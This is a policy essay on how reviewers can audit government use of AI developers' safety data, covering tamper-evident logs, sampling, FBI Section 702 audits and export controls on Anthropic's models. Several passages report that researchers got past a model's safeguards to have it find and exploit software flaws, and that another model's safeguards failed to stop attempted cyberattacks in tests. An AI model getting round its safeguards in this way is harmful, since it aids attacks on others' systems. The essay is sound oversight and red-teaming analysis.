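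A leaker can defeat a mark made of small wording changes by paraphrasing, and two readers can find the changes by comparing copies. The mark also shows which copy leaked, but not who leaked it, because a colleague may have photographed it on someone's desk. The system should not change the wording of transcripts, since they are evidence, and the agency should keep an unmarked original.

### Protecting the log

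The people who run the log may have something to hide, but an agency can make tampering visible by linking the entries together. For each entry, the system computes a short code, called a hash, from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An administrator with enough access could hide a change by recomputing the hashes from that entry on, so each day the agency should send the latest hash to the reviewer, who can check the log against it. The agency could send it to the developer too, because a hash doesn't reveal who read what.

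This protects entries only after they are written. It can't show that an entry was accurate when the system wrote it, or that the system logged every use.

Logs also have to outlast the review. If the annual review of 2027 starts in March 2028 and finishes that December, an entry from January 2027 will be nearly two years old by then, and a dispute about it may last longer. Three years is a sensible minimum, and the draft clauses would have developers keep their test records for the same period. The agency can still delete the company's file on schedule and keep only the log entries about it.

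### How many entries to check

Few reviewers can investigate every entry, since each may involve an interview and a search through related papers. Suppose an agency's log for a year has 10,000 entries, 20 of which record improper uses, and the reviewer can check 300 chosen at random. These numbers and the others in this part and the next are illustrative, except where they come from a named audit.

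Each improper entry has a 3 percent chance of being in the sample and a 97 percent chance of escaping it. The reviewer finds nothing only if all 20 escape, and the chance of that is about 0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 54 percent. Her chance of finding at least one is therefore about 46 percent. With N entries, K of them improper, and n checks, the general formula is:

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^K

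The result is approximate because the formula treats each entry's chance of being missed as independent of the others. In this example, it differs from the exact result by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

| Improper uses in the log | Entries checked, out of 10,000 | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 46% |
| 10 (another 10 never logged) | 300 | 26% |
| 1 | 300 | 3% |
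| 20 | 1,390 | 95% |
| 10 (another 10 never logged) | 2,590 | 95% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% |

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every improper use she sees. If half of the 20 officials typed a false reason that fooled her, her chance of finding an improper use would be 26 percent, the same as if the agency had never logged those uses.

Suppose she checks 300 entries and finds nothing wrong. She can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that no more than about 98 of the 10,000 entries were improper, because a larger number would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. That result is useful if she was worried about routine abuse, but weak if she was worried about a few officials. If she had initially thought the log was equally likely to hold no improper entries or exactly 20, the clean sample should raise her confidence that it holds none only from 50 to about 65 percent.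 The sample would give her no information about uses that the agency never logged.

Small samples work well for finding common faults. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general looked at 29 FBI applications for surveillance warrants and found fault with all of them, according to Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020). Even if only one application in ten had a fault, a random sample of that size would include at least one faulty application about 95 percent of the time. But a small random sample would probably miss a misuse of safety data that happens once a year, so the reviewer has to look for it in particular places.

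### Random and risk-based selection

Risk-based selection means choosing the log entries most likely to show improper use. For safety data, those might include bulk downloads, access at night, access by people whose jobs have no obvious connection with the file, and access to a company's records shortly before a decision about its contract.

Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 entries have one of these features and that 12 of the 20 improper ones are among them. The reviewer still has time for 300 checks, so she randomly picks 200 of the 500 and 100 of the rest. She is now almost certain to find at least one of the 12. Her chance of finding a single grave misuse is 40 percent if it has one of the features and about 1 percent if it doesn't.

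The weakness of this approach is that the reviewer checks only about 1 percent of the entries that don't look suspicious. An official who knows what she looks for can read the file at eleven in the morning and download nothing. The 100 random checks mean that he can't be sure of escaping, and they are her only basis for estimating how much misuse the rest of the log contains. The estimate will be rough, because even if all 100 are clean, there could still be up to about 280 improper entries among the other 9,500.

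The Justice Department's National Security Division, whose lawyers audit the FBI's searches, combines full review with sampling. Under a 2024 law, it reviewed every search that the FBI had labelled as being for an American, and it also reviewed every batch job, in which an employee runs many search terms at once. It sampled the searches labelled as not being for Americans. In a random sample of 498, the auditors found four that broke the rules, two of which were searches for Americans with the wrong label. An agency that asked staff to label sensitive uses of safety data would similarly need to sample the uses they had labelled routine.

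Improper entries also cluster around particular people. In that year's sampling, the auditors found 66 searches for Americans under the wrong label, and one FBI employee relying on outdated guidance accounted for 37 of them. A reviewer who finds one bad entry should therefore pull the rest of that person's entries, because she will often learn more from them than from another random draw.

### What the audits of FBI searches found

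For several years after Congress created Section 702 in 2008, audits found few serious problems. From about 2016 they found a growing number of improper searches, many by staff who misunderstood the rule. The rule requires FBI employees to have specific facts suggesting that a search will probably produce foreign intelligence, but some were checking people with little more reason than to see what came up. Batch jobs multiplied the errors because one bad reason could cover thousands of names.

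In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practices violated the statute and the Constitution. But the auditors kept finding violations in 2020 and 2021, including searches for members of Congress, people arrested during the 2020 protests and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

The court counted more than 278,000 improper searches in an April 2022 opinion that became public a year later, according to Locke Step in the newsletter *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. The figure is better evidence of how much data the FBI searched improperly than of how often its staff made bad decisions, since the 19,000 searches of the donors probably came from one decision. An agency's log of safety data should link all the entries from one bulk download, so that a reviewer can count both the entries and the decisions behind them.

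The number of searches for Americans' data then fell sharply. The government counts these searches over the 12 months to the end of November. The table's figures up to 2024 come from the inspector general. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports the last figure, from an FBI letter to Congress.

| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans | Main changes during the year |
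|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | New internal audit office |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Searches exclude Section 702 data by default; lawyers approve batch jobs of 100 or more; staff type their reasons |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Deputy director approves searches involving politicians or journalists; lawyers approve those involving religious groups |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated negligence; reason required before the search; lawyers approve all batch jobs |
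| 2024 | 5,518 (incomplete) | Lawyers approve every search for an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 (incomplete) | FBI switches off a filter that ran unlogged searches, then restores it with logging |

The 2025 figure rose by about a third, though from a low base. The director of national intelligence's office said that it had "increased slightly", according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report*. The Record reports that only 28 percent of the searches returned any data in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before.

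The searches that remained mostly followed the rules. In the year after the 2024 law, the auditors reviewed 9,089 searches for Americans and judged 127 improper. Of those, 68 failed the legal test for a search, including 37 that were typing errors. In 18 cases the employee did not have enough facts to justify the search.

### The searches that nobody logged

The last two counts are incomplete because FBI staff could also find Americans' messages with a filter. After calling up a foreign target's messages, they could pick one person from a list of those who had written to him and read only that person's messages. The system did not treat this as a search, so it required no reason or approval and kept no record. The auditors learned of the filter in August 2024, apparently from watching FBI staff at work. Their weekly reviews of every labelled search could not have revealed it. The FBI switched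 the filter off early in 2025 and later restored it with logging.

Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the true number of searches in 2024 and 2025 is unknown, and so is how often staff followed the rules. The auditors thought most of the filtered searches would have met the legal test, because each narrowed a search that had probably met it already, but they had no records to check this.

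The problem may extend to other tools and agencies. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, cites press reports that in March 2026 the surveillance court criticised a second filter at the FBI and similar tools at the NSA and the CIA. The opinion is still classified. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* contrasts these reports with a claim by Kash Patel, the FBI director, that the bureau's searches are more than 99 percent compliant. The government's fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives 98.9 percent, but that figure covers only searches that the FBI had identified as searches for Americans and that auditors had reviewed. Both figures could be correct even if many unlogged searches broke the rules.

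A reviewer of safety data can test a log for missing entries by asking a staff member to use harmless test files in every way the system allows, including search, filters, printing and export, then checking whether the log recorded each use. If 50 test uses produced 45 entries, the log would be about 90 percent complete for the functions she tested. The five missing entries would matter more than the percentage, because they would probably all come from one function that someone had forgotten to connect to the log. She should repeat the test after every software update. She can also compare the log with records that other people keep, such as e-mail server logs and the developer's record of who connected to its model.

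### Did audits or system design cause the fall?

The biggest drop in searches for Americans followed a change to a default setting. Until mid-2021, when FBI employees searched several databases at once, the system included Section 702 data unless they excluded it, so many searched it without meaning to or knowing. The FBI reversed the setting on its two main systems in June and August 2021, and searches for Americans fell by 96 percent in the next reporting year. The 2021 figure was unusually high because of large batch jobs in one investigation of foreign hackers, but they still fell by 86 percent from their 2020 level. In 2022 the surveillance court said the change of default was the only apparent explanation for the early decline.

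The audits contributed to that change by showing that staff were searching the data by accident. The Justice Department's leaders then ordered the FBI to fix the setting. Without the audits, the FBI might have kept training staff to avoid accidental searches that its own software was causing.

The effects of audits and design on the quality of searches are harder to separate. The share of audited searches that failed the legal test fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and to less than 1 percent after the 2024 law. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thinks having staff type their reasons probably helped, both by making them think before searching and by giving auditors something to assess. PCLOB, the US privacy board, concluded in 2026 that requiring advance approval had helped reduce violations. But the FBI introduced so many changes in a few years that the inspector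 general did not try to measure the effect of each.

Since June 2023, one field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including searches for foreigners, for which the rules elsewhere do not require them. Comparing its errors on those searches with errors at similar offices may give a rough idea of what the two controls add.

Part of the fall may also come from staff skipping searches they ought to run. FBI staff told the inspector general that some colleagues had done this because of the paperwork, "audit fatigue" or fear of what they called "FISA jail", the suspension and retraining that can follow a mistake. None of those who run searches said they had done it themselves, and nobody has studied how common it is. With safety data, an analyst might similarly leave an incident report unopened when it could have helped her warn a bank. If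 the use of reports drops after an audit, a reviewer should ask staff what they have stopped doing before she counts the drop as a success.

The FBI's record suggests that an agency receiving safety data should fix the system's settings first. An agency-wide search should leave out incident records unless the user asks for them, which would prevent accidental access from the first day. Settings also keep working without constant attention, whereas audits need staff. By 2025 the FBI's internal audit office had three employees and three contractors reviewing national security work, and more than a dozen vacancies. The bureau planned to merge the office into another division, and Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program before Democrats take over* (2026) reports that the FBI closed an office that monitored for Section 702 abuses. Patel has said that every search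 now gets a "continuous double audit". But auditors are the most likely to discover that a setting has stopped working, as they did with the filter.

The 2024 law also set an end date, 20 April 2026 at the latest, for the Justice Department's duty to review every search for an American. Section 702 lapsed that June. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027 under existing court orders. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House passed a bill in April that would have required the director of national intelligence's office to review every FBI search for an American each month, but the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up. By late November 2026 Congress had not renewed the law. If Congress wants reviews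 of safety data to last, it should avoid putting the duty to audit in a law that expires every few years.

### Uses that leave no entry

Suppose a CAISSI analyst opens a company's evaluation results to prepare a test, which is a proper use. The log shows her name, the time and an honest reason. At lunch she describes the results to a colleague who is negotiating a contract with the same company. The log entry is still accurate and would not make a reviewer suspicious.

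An agency can ask staff to log briefings as uses of the data, with a list of those present and a sentence on what they heard. This will capture formal meetings and help careful officials protect themselves. It won't capture an analyst discussing the data over lunch unless she reports it, and she will be less likely to do so if she knows it was wrong.

Misuse of remembered information is harder still to detect, because it may come long after the access. An official who reads how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face may move to another agency a year later, taking no files but remembering the method. The agency can keep a list of everyone who has read each company's data and check it when people change jobs or join a negotiation. Companies on EU stock markets already keep similar lists of people with inside information. A manager could use the list to keep the official away from work where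 he would find it hard to ignore what he knew, though the list can't show whether he used that knowledge.

A reviewer can also start from the agency's decisions instead of its log. An agency might record 10,000 uses of safety data in a year but make only 30 significant decisions about the companies that supplied it, such as contract awards, export controls and enforcement cases. She could examine all 30. For each decision, she would compare the people who took part with the people who had read that company's data, then interview those on both lists and read the drafts they commented on. This might identify the contract negotiator if the analyst briefed him at a recorded meeting, but not if they discussed the data over lunch. The method would also work badly in a small agency, where the few people who understand frontier models would be on every list.

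## Decide whether a use was proper

Once a reviewer knows who used a company's data and how, she has to judge whether the use was proper. She can rarely look up the answer, because agencies and developers have written down few limits on use. But she can ask the same five questions about every use and note what evidence supports each answer.

### Five questions

Suppose a State Department lawyer sent Anthropic's visa report to a prosecutor, and Anthropic's cover letter had said the report was for securing the department's websites. Both details are invented.

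1. What did the company give the data for? The best evidence is what both sides wrote at the time, such as the agreement, the cover letter or the agency's request. Later statements are weaker, because by then each side has a reason to remember things differently. Here the purpose was website security, so prosecution is a new use.
2. Did anyone authorise the new use? Permission can come from a statute, the agreement or the company's consent. The person who gave it must also have had the power to do so. The lawyer's supervisor could not consent on Anthropic's behalf.
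3. Was the use necessary? The reviewer asks whether the official could have done the job with less data or none. The prosecutor could have subpoenaed the report from Anthropic, whose lawyers could then have objected. She should judge this by what officials knew on the day, since a step that looks excessive a month later may have looked sensible then.
4. Did the agency tell the company? Secrecy can be justified, for instance if a warning would let someone destroy evidence. In that case the reviewer asks who approved the secrecy and when it ended.
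5. Would the company have shared the data if it had known that officials would follow this rule? The rule here would be that the State Department may pass incident reports to prosecutors. Anthropic's own answer would reflect its own case, so the reviewer should imagine a developer that doesn't yet know whether it will ever have an embarrassing incident. If such a developer would send two vague paragraphs, the rule would cost the government more information than it gained. Where a law compels reporting, the question is how candid the report would be.

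A use that breaks a binding limit is improper, however useful it was. If the official had permission, the last three answers help the reviewer judge whether the use was also wise and fair. If no rule existed, she has to rely mostly on those three answers.

### How much depends on the wording

A 2025 dispute over US tax records shows how a judge can apply an exact limit. Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax records confidential, with listed exceptions. Congress tightened it in 1976, after Richard Nixon's White House sought the tax records of his opponents. One exception lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) give another agency certain information for a non-tax criminal investigation. The agency's request must state the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the law it is investigating under and why the information may be relevant. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in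 the investigation may use the information.

In April 2025 the IRS agreed to supply addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Judge Dabney Friedrich declined to block the agreement in May, because its terms allowed only what the statute allowed. ICE then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000. In November another judge in the same court, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, suspended the policy after finding that the IRS had probably broken the law. ICE had named a single official as personally engaged in all those investigations, and the IRS had not made sure that each request included a proper address. The government appealed.

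Judge Kollar-Kotelly could compare the requests with the statute's list without deciding whether the deportations were good policy or whether immigrants would stop filing tax returns. The two rulings also show why a reviewer of safety data should read the individual requests as well as the agreement.

The table shows how each of three kinds of limit applies when an official opens an enforcement case after reading a company's incident report.

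| Limit | Example | What the reviewer compares | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact statute | CIRCIA, the 2022 cyber incident law: no enforcement based solely on the company's own report | The case file and the report | Improper if the file has no other source |
| Vague agreement | "National security testing" | The case and what both sides said when they signed | Open to argument, unless the case has nothing to do with security |
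| No written limit | Reports to the Super Intelligence Force | The case and the other ways of getting the evidence | Not a breach of the terms, but possibly unnecessary, secretive or likely to discourage reporting |

When an agreement is vague, public statements can help clarify its purpose. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane said the company had given the government early access to GPT-5.5 for national security testing (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said*). An official could plausibly claim that this purpose covers using the results to decide whether the model was safe to export, but not to bargain over the price of a government contract.

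Some general laws apply even when the sharing terms set no limit. For example, the First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for its speech. But the reviewer would have to prove that the speech was the motive, which is much harder than finding a breach of a written requirement, such as a missing address on a form.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted partners, had fewer. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company in a letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either version. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. The letter gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's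 letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

The information that prompted the letter seems to have come from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* cites a Politico report, based on an unnamed source, that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

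The government also had its own test results. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it worked with US officials to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. CAISI's results apparently had little influence on the decision.

Officials had serious reasons to worry. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, says the administration warned Anthropic about the bypass and imposed the controls reluctantly after the company refused to fix it. He denies that the administration's earlier disputes with Anthropic played any part, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Semafor also reports, citing one unnamed person, that officials suspected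 a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. If officials believed all this, they may have thought even a weekend's delay was dangerous.

Much of this remains allegation. As Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, pointed out three days after the letter, almost everything in the public record was second-hand, much of it from people with an interest in the outcome. A reviewer would need records to settle at least five claims:

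| Claim | Who makes it | What disputes or weakens it | Record that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refused to fix a serious bypass | Sacks | Anthropic says the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing unique to Mythos | Notes of the calls between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| A China-linked group had accessed Mythos | An unnamed person; the White House has also cited Chinese access | Anthropic says officials never raised it | The intelligence report and its date |
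| The administration asked Amazon for feedback | An unnamed person | Amazon won't discuss it | The request to Amazon |
| Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable | A source familiar with Anthropic's position | Officials say they spent nearly 24 hours seeking a voluntary withdrawal | E-mails and call logs from 11 and 12 June |
| CAISI found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | CAISI has published no report | CAISI's test reports, before and after 12 June |

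If officials relied on CAISI's results, they probably stayed within the purpose of the testing, since both the tests and the letter concerned national security. Their legal authority is less certain. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown says Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely is not an export. The firm accepts that there was a factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence services would get the model, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world.

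Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary testing of frontier models. The order expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing requirements for those models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The disclaimer did not stop Commerce from using its separate powers under export law. But a company that volunteered a model for testing under the order might not expect the results to be used to justify a licence requirement, so a reviewer should check whether they were.

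Anthropic's strongest argument is that the controls were unnecessary. It later tested eight other models, including much weaker ones, and says all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. A reviewer could not hold officials to test results they did not yet have, but she could ask whether anyone called CAISI on 12 June to find out if weaker models could do the same. If CAISI had favourable results that nobody at the top read, officials neglected Anthropic's data rather than misused it, and users around the world lost both models for more than two weeks. The reviewer would need to look for neglect as well as misuse to catch this.

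The government gave Anthropic poor notice of the basis for its order. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence, and the company had to work out which report the order was based on.

On 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic promised to give it earlier access to the company's most capable models, notify officials quickly of significant bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic's published list of commitments does not limit how agencies may use what they learn. The company describes the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and it may have offered them freely. The reviewer would also read the correspondence from 12 to 30 June to see whether any official made lifting the controls depend on them. If one did, the government used its export powers to obtain more safety data, possibly on terms that Anthropic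 would have refused in May.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's previews of GPT-5.6 probably helped officials decide to restrict the model's release. The company had been showing it to the government for about a month when it launched the model on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The launch reached only about 20 companies. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy had asked for the limit. An unnamed source said they did so because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

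The request looks proper on the first two questions. OpenAI gave the previews so that officials could assess the model before its release, and a request that a company accepts needs little legal authority. But OpenAI accepted it while Anthropic's models were subject to export controls, so its agreement is weak evidence that it was happy with the process. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

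Citing The Information, Kundu reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* that the government's reason for the delay was to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments could get the model. That is a reasonable aim if the agencies used the time for it. OpenAI thought the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decisions to delay and then approve the release. A reviewer would therefore ask which agency tested GPT-5.6 during the delay, what it found and whether it told OpenAI.

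The choice of customers is harder to justify. Axios says the government approved the customers, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Approving customers would also have given officials valuable commercial information about which firms were about to get a powerful tool before their competitors.

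Kundu notes that the criteria for approving customers were unclear. A reviewer would need to know which companies, if any, officials refused, why they refused them, and which officials took part. Officials could easily defend refusing a company for poor protection against theft if someone had recorded that reason at the time. If they had refused several companies that were in dispute with the administration, and the file contained no reasons, the reviewer would have to question the officials.

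### Threats against companies that don't cooperate

Emil Michael, who is building the force's reporting system, said in an interview that he would use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. This threat doesn't by itself show that anyone has misused data.

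The warning could be legitimate. Without a clear federal reporting duty, officials have few other ways to make a reluctant company act. If a company refused to repair a model that a foreign army was using to break into American networks, export controls would be a reasonable response. The case would be different if "cooperate" meant accepting military uses of a model or handing over data the government has no legal right to.

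If Commerce later imposed controls on a company that had resisted Michael, the reviewer would start with the licensing file. One of the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited in June applies only if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will be used for a foreign military's intelligence work. A company's refusal to fix a known bypass bears on that risk, but its refusal to share an internal report usually doesn't. She would check whether the file identified such a risk before the company refused, whether Michael or his staff took part in the decision, and whether Commerce had treated a more cooperative company with a similar model the same way.

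The threat also affects how she reads every later agreement. Officials may say that a company consented to a use of its data, but she should give that consent less weight if the company feared losing its foreign customers.

### The trade commission's inquiry

On 30 September 2026 a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Stan names the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, as one of the Super Intelligence Force's leaders, so he also helps run the body to which those developers must report their failures.

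None of this shows that Ferguson has passed on a report. The inquiry began before the force existed, so reports to the force can't have started it. The government could also argue that the FTC is the right agency to investigate companies that mislead consumers, and that it can demand the same records under its own legal powers. A company shouldn't be able to put an incident beyond the FTC's reach by telling the force about it first.

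US courts generally let civil and criminal investigators work on the same case at the same time and share evidence, unless the government acts in bad faith, for example by deceiving a company about why it wants information. A similar test would work here. If an official told Anthropic that the force wanted the visa report only to protect government websites, while planning to give it to FTC investigators, that would be deception even if no written limit covered the report's use.

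The reviewer would compare the questions the FTC asked companies before and after the force began work in October. A demand that used details found only in a report to the force would suggest that someone had passed them on. She would also need Ferguson's notes from the force's meetings and any record that he had stepped back from one of his two roles when they conflicted.

The law is more exact about information that passes the other way, from the FTC to the force. The FTC Act protects the confidentiality of what companies hand over in an investigation. The commission may share it with other federal law enforcement agencies if they first certify that they will keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement. If Ferguson told the other leaders of the force what a company had answered, the reviewer could look for that certificate.

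### Testing by US agencies before AISI

US officials have reportedly asked developers to let American agencies test new models before AISI does. Because this request concerns when a company shares its model with AISI, the reviewer has to ask what the US agencies would do with their earlier access.

The government can argue that it should be the first to learn about a dangerous product made by an American company. A new model might reveal flaws in American weapons or power stations, and officials may want to repair them before any foreign government, even a friendly one, finds out. The June executive order already invites developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, and the same arrangement could give US agencies a head start over foreign governments.

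But AISI may be better than CAISI at finding problems. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published safety information on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. If AISI has to wait until the last week before release, the company may have too little time to fix the problems AISI finds. A two-day head start to check critical systems would be easier to justify than a 30-day one with no stated reason.

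A reviewer would need the request, the dates on which each institute received each model, and the log of what US agencies did between those dates. For every flaw the agencies found during that time, she should ask when they told the company. If AISI reported the same flaw two weeks later and the company hadn't known about it, she would want to know why the US agency hadn't reported it.

### Software flaws that an agency could keep

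Suppose a US agency uses an unreleased model to find a previously unknown flaw in widely used hospital software. The US government decides whether to disclose such a flaw or keep it for its own use through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An "equity" is an agency's interest in the outcome. The FBI might want to use the flaw to get into suspects' computers, while the Commerce Department might worry about the companies that sell the software.

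An agency that finds a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which should notify the other agencies within one business day. Those agencies have five business days to claim an interest. If the agencies can't agree, a board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members weigh how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, what intelligence it could yield and how disclosure would affect companies and allies. If the decision is to disclose the flaw, the agency that submitted it should normally tell the maker within seven business days. If the decision is to keep it secret, the board should reconsider every year until the flaw becomes public.

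The process gives the reviewer a written procedure and dates to check, which few other uses of safety data have. But its charter excludes some problems, including owners' mistakes in configuring their systems, so it does not protect the owner of a badly configured server. The charter also recognises that agreements with foreign governments or companies may restrict what the US government can disclose. A confidentiality clause meant to protect a developer could therefore give an agency a reason not to warn the hospital software's maker. Developers should write into their agreements that confidentiality does not cover flaws in other people's products.

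Congress requires the director of national intelligence to report on the process every year, but the public version reveals little. The intelligence committees receive a classified version that gives the number of flaws agencies submitted, disclosed to makers or the public, and excluded from review. The public version covers only disclosed flaws and how many of those the makers are known to have fixed. The first public count, for 2023, was 39, including ten that officials had already considered in an earlier year. Without the number of flaws the agencies kept secret, outsiders can't tell whether 39 was most of the flaws or a small share.

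Frontier models could find more flaws than this process can handle. The charter has agencies discuss flaws one at a time, which may be manageable for dozens a year but not for thousands. The June executive order set up a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. A reviewer should find out whether a flaw that a company sends to the clearinghouse can reach officials who break into foreign systems, and whether anyone has ruled that out in writing.

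Bypasses of a model's own safeguards are harder to classify. An agency would normally have little reason to hide a bypass of Claude from Anthropic, but it might want to keep one that worked on a Chinese model. The reviewer could compare how officials respond to bypasses in different companies' models. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale that would score each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. If Commerce acted against a low-scoring bypass in one company's model and ignored a high-scoring one in another's, the reviewer would have a reason to ask for both files. Companies that make such models should not be the only ones to set the scores.

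For any software flaw, the reviewer needs the dates on which the agency learned of it, submitted it (or the reason it did not), and told the software's maker, along with a list of any operations that used the flaw in between. Developers can make the question less important by telling the maker before they tell the government, because an agency gains little by keeping a flaw secret when the maker is already fixing it.

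## Report the findings and obtain a remedy

If the reviewer concludes that a State Department official had no authority to send Anthropic's visa report to prosecutors, she can write a classified report, publish a summary, notify Anthropic or refer the official for prosecution. She will often do more than one of these, and each can spread the information she is trying to protect.

### Four ways to report

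A classified report can name the official, quote the file and describe the weakness in the model or the website. It goes to the head of the agency and usually to the congressional committees that oversee the agency, so the people who can change the procedure get the full findings. Anthropic's staff may lack the clearance to read it, and the public won't know whether the agency acted on it.

A public summary puts more pressure on the agency and helps other companies decide whether to keep sharing. The reviewer can safely publish that an official sent a company's report to prosecutors without permission. It is riskier to publish that an agency did nothing for two months about a bypass of a model's safeguards, because attackers would learn that the bypass exists and might look for it. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the reviewer can set a publication date that leaves time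 for a repair. Waiting helps less if anyone can download the model, because the developer can't fix copies people already have.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much a summary can safely contain. The two institutes published it on 23 July, a few days before the Chinese company Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. They reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests, and that on average it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack. The best American models, which they tested with safeguards off, averaged 28.5 steps. The assessment doesn't name those models or explain how to carry out the steps.

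Hiding a company's identity is harder in a report about an agency's conduct. Only five developers have announced testing agreements with CAISI, so a phrase like "a company in dispute with the government" could identify one of them. The reviewer should let the company check the draft for such clues.

She can also publish one part of a report and classify the rest. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators asked for a reply in this form when they wrote to the administration about its limits on access to AI models. The agency may press her to move every embarrassing finding into the classified annex. If she states in the public part how many findings the annex contains, readers will at least know that they exist.

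A developer such as Anthropic has the most reason to act on a finding of misuse, and once notified it could object, sue or refuse to send the next report. But notice may also warn a suspect or expose a secret operation. The agency at fault may also control what the company learns. The June executive order lets the director of the NSA decide when to share the government's assessments of models' cyber abilities with developers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). If NSA staff had misused one of those assessments, their own director could decide whether the developer saw it. A better rule would require the reviewer to notify the company within 30 days unless a judge agreed to a delay.

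Other victims need to be told too. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) says the October guidance asks companies to warn even the owners of compromised systems that were not the agent's final target. Agencies that mishandle a company's report could likewise warn the owners of affected systems. Otherwise, the university with the flawed server might not hear about a leak until someone had used the flaw.

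An inspector general who has reasonable grounds to suspect a federal crime must refer the matter to the attorney general. Prosecutors can search phones and compel testimony, but she may have to pause her own interviews to avoid damaging their case. They may also ask for the company's incident record as evidence. If their department is investigating the company, her referral about one improper transfer could lead to another improper transfer. She can start by sending only the access logs and the register of copies, which may be enough to identify the official responsible.

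### The halt to CAISI's publications

An agency's routine publications can also expose misuse, because outsiders can compare what its experts found with what officials later did. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, says that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials gave the instruction while the government was carrying out the executive order of 2 June. The article, which relies on unnamed sources, also says that CAISI was still testing models internally and that some officials saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over testing.

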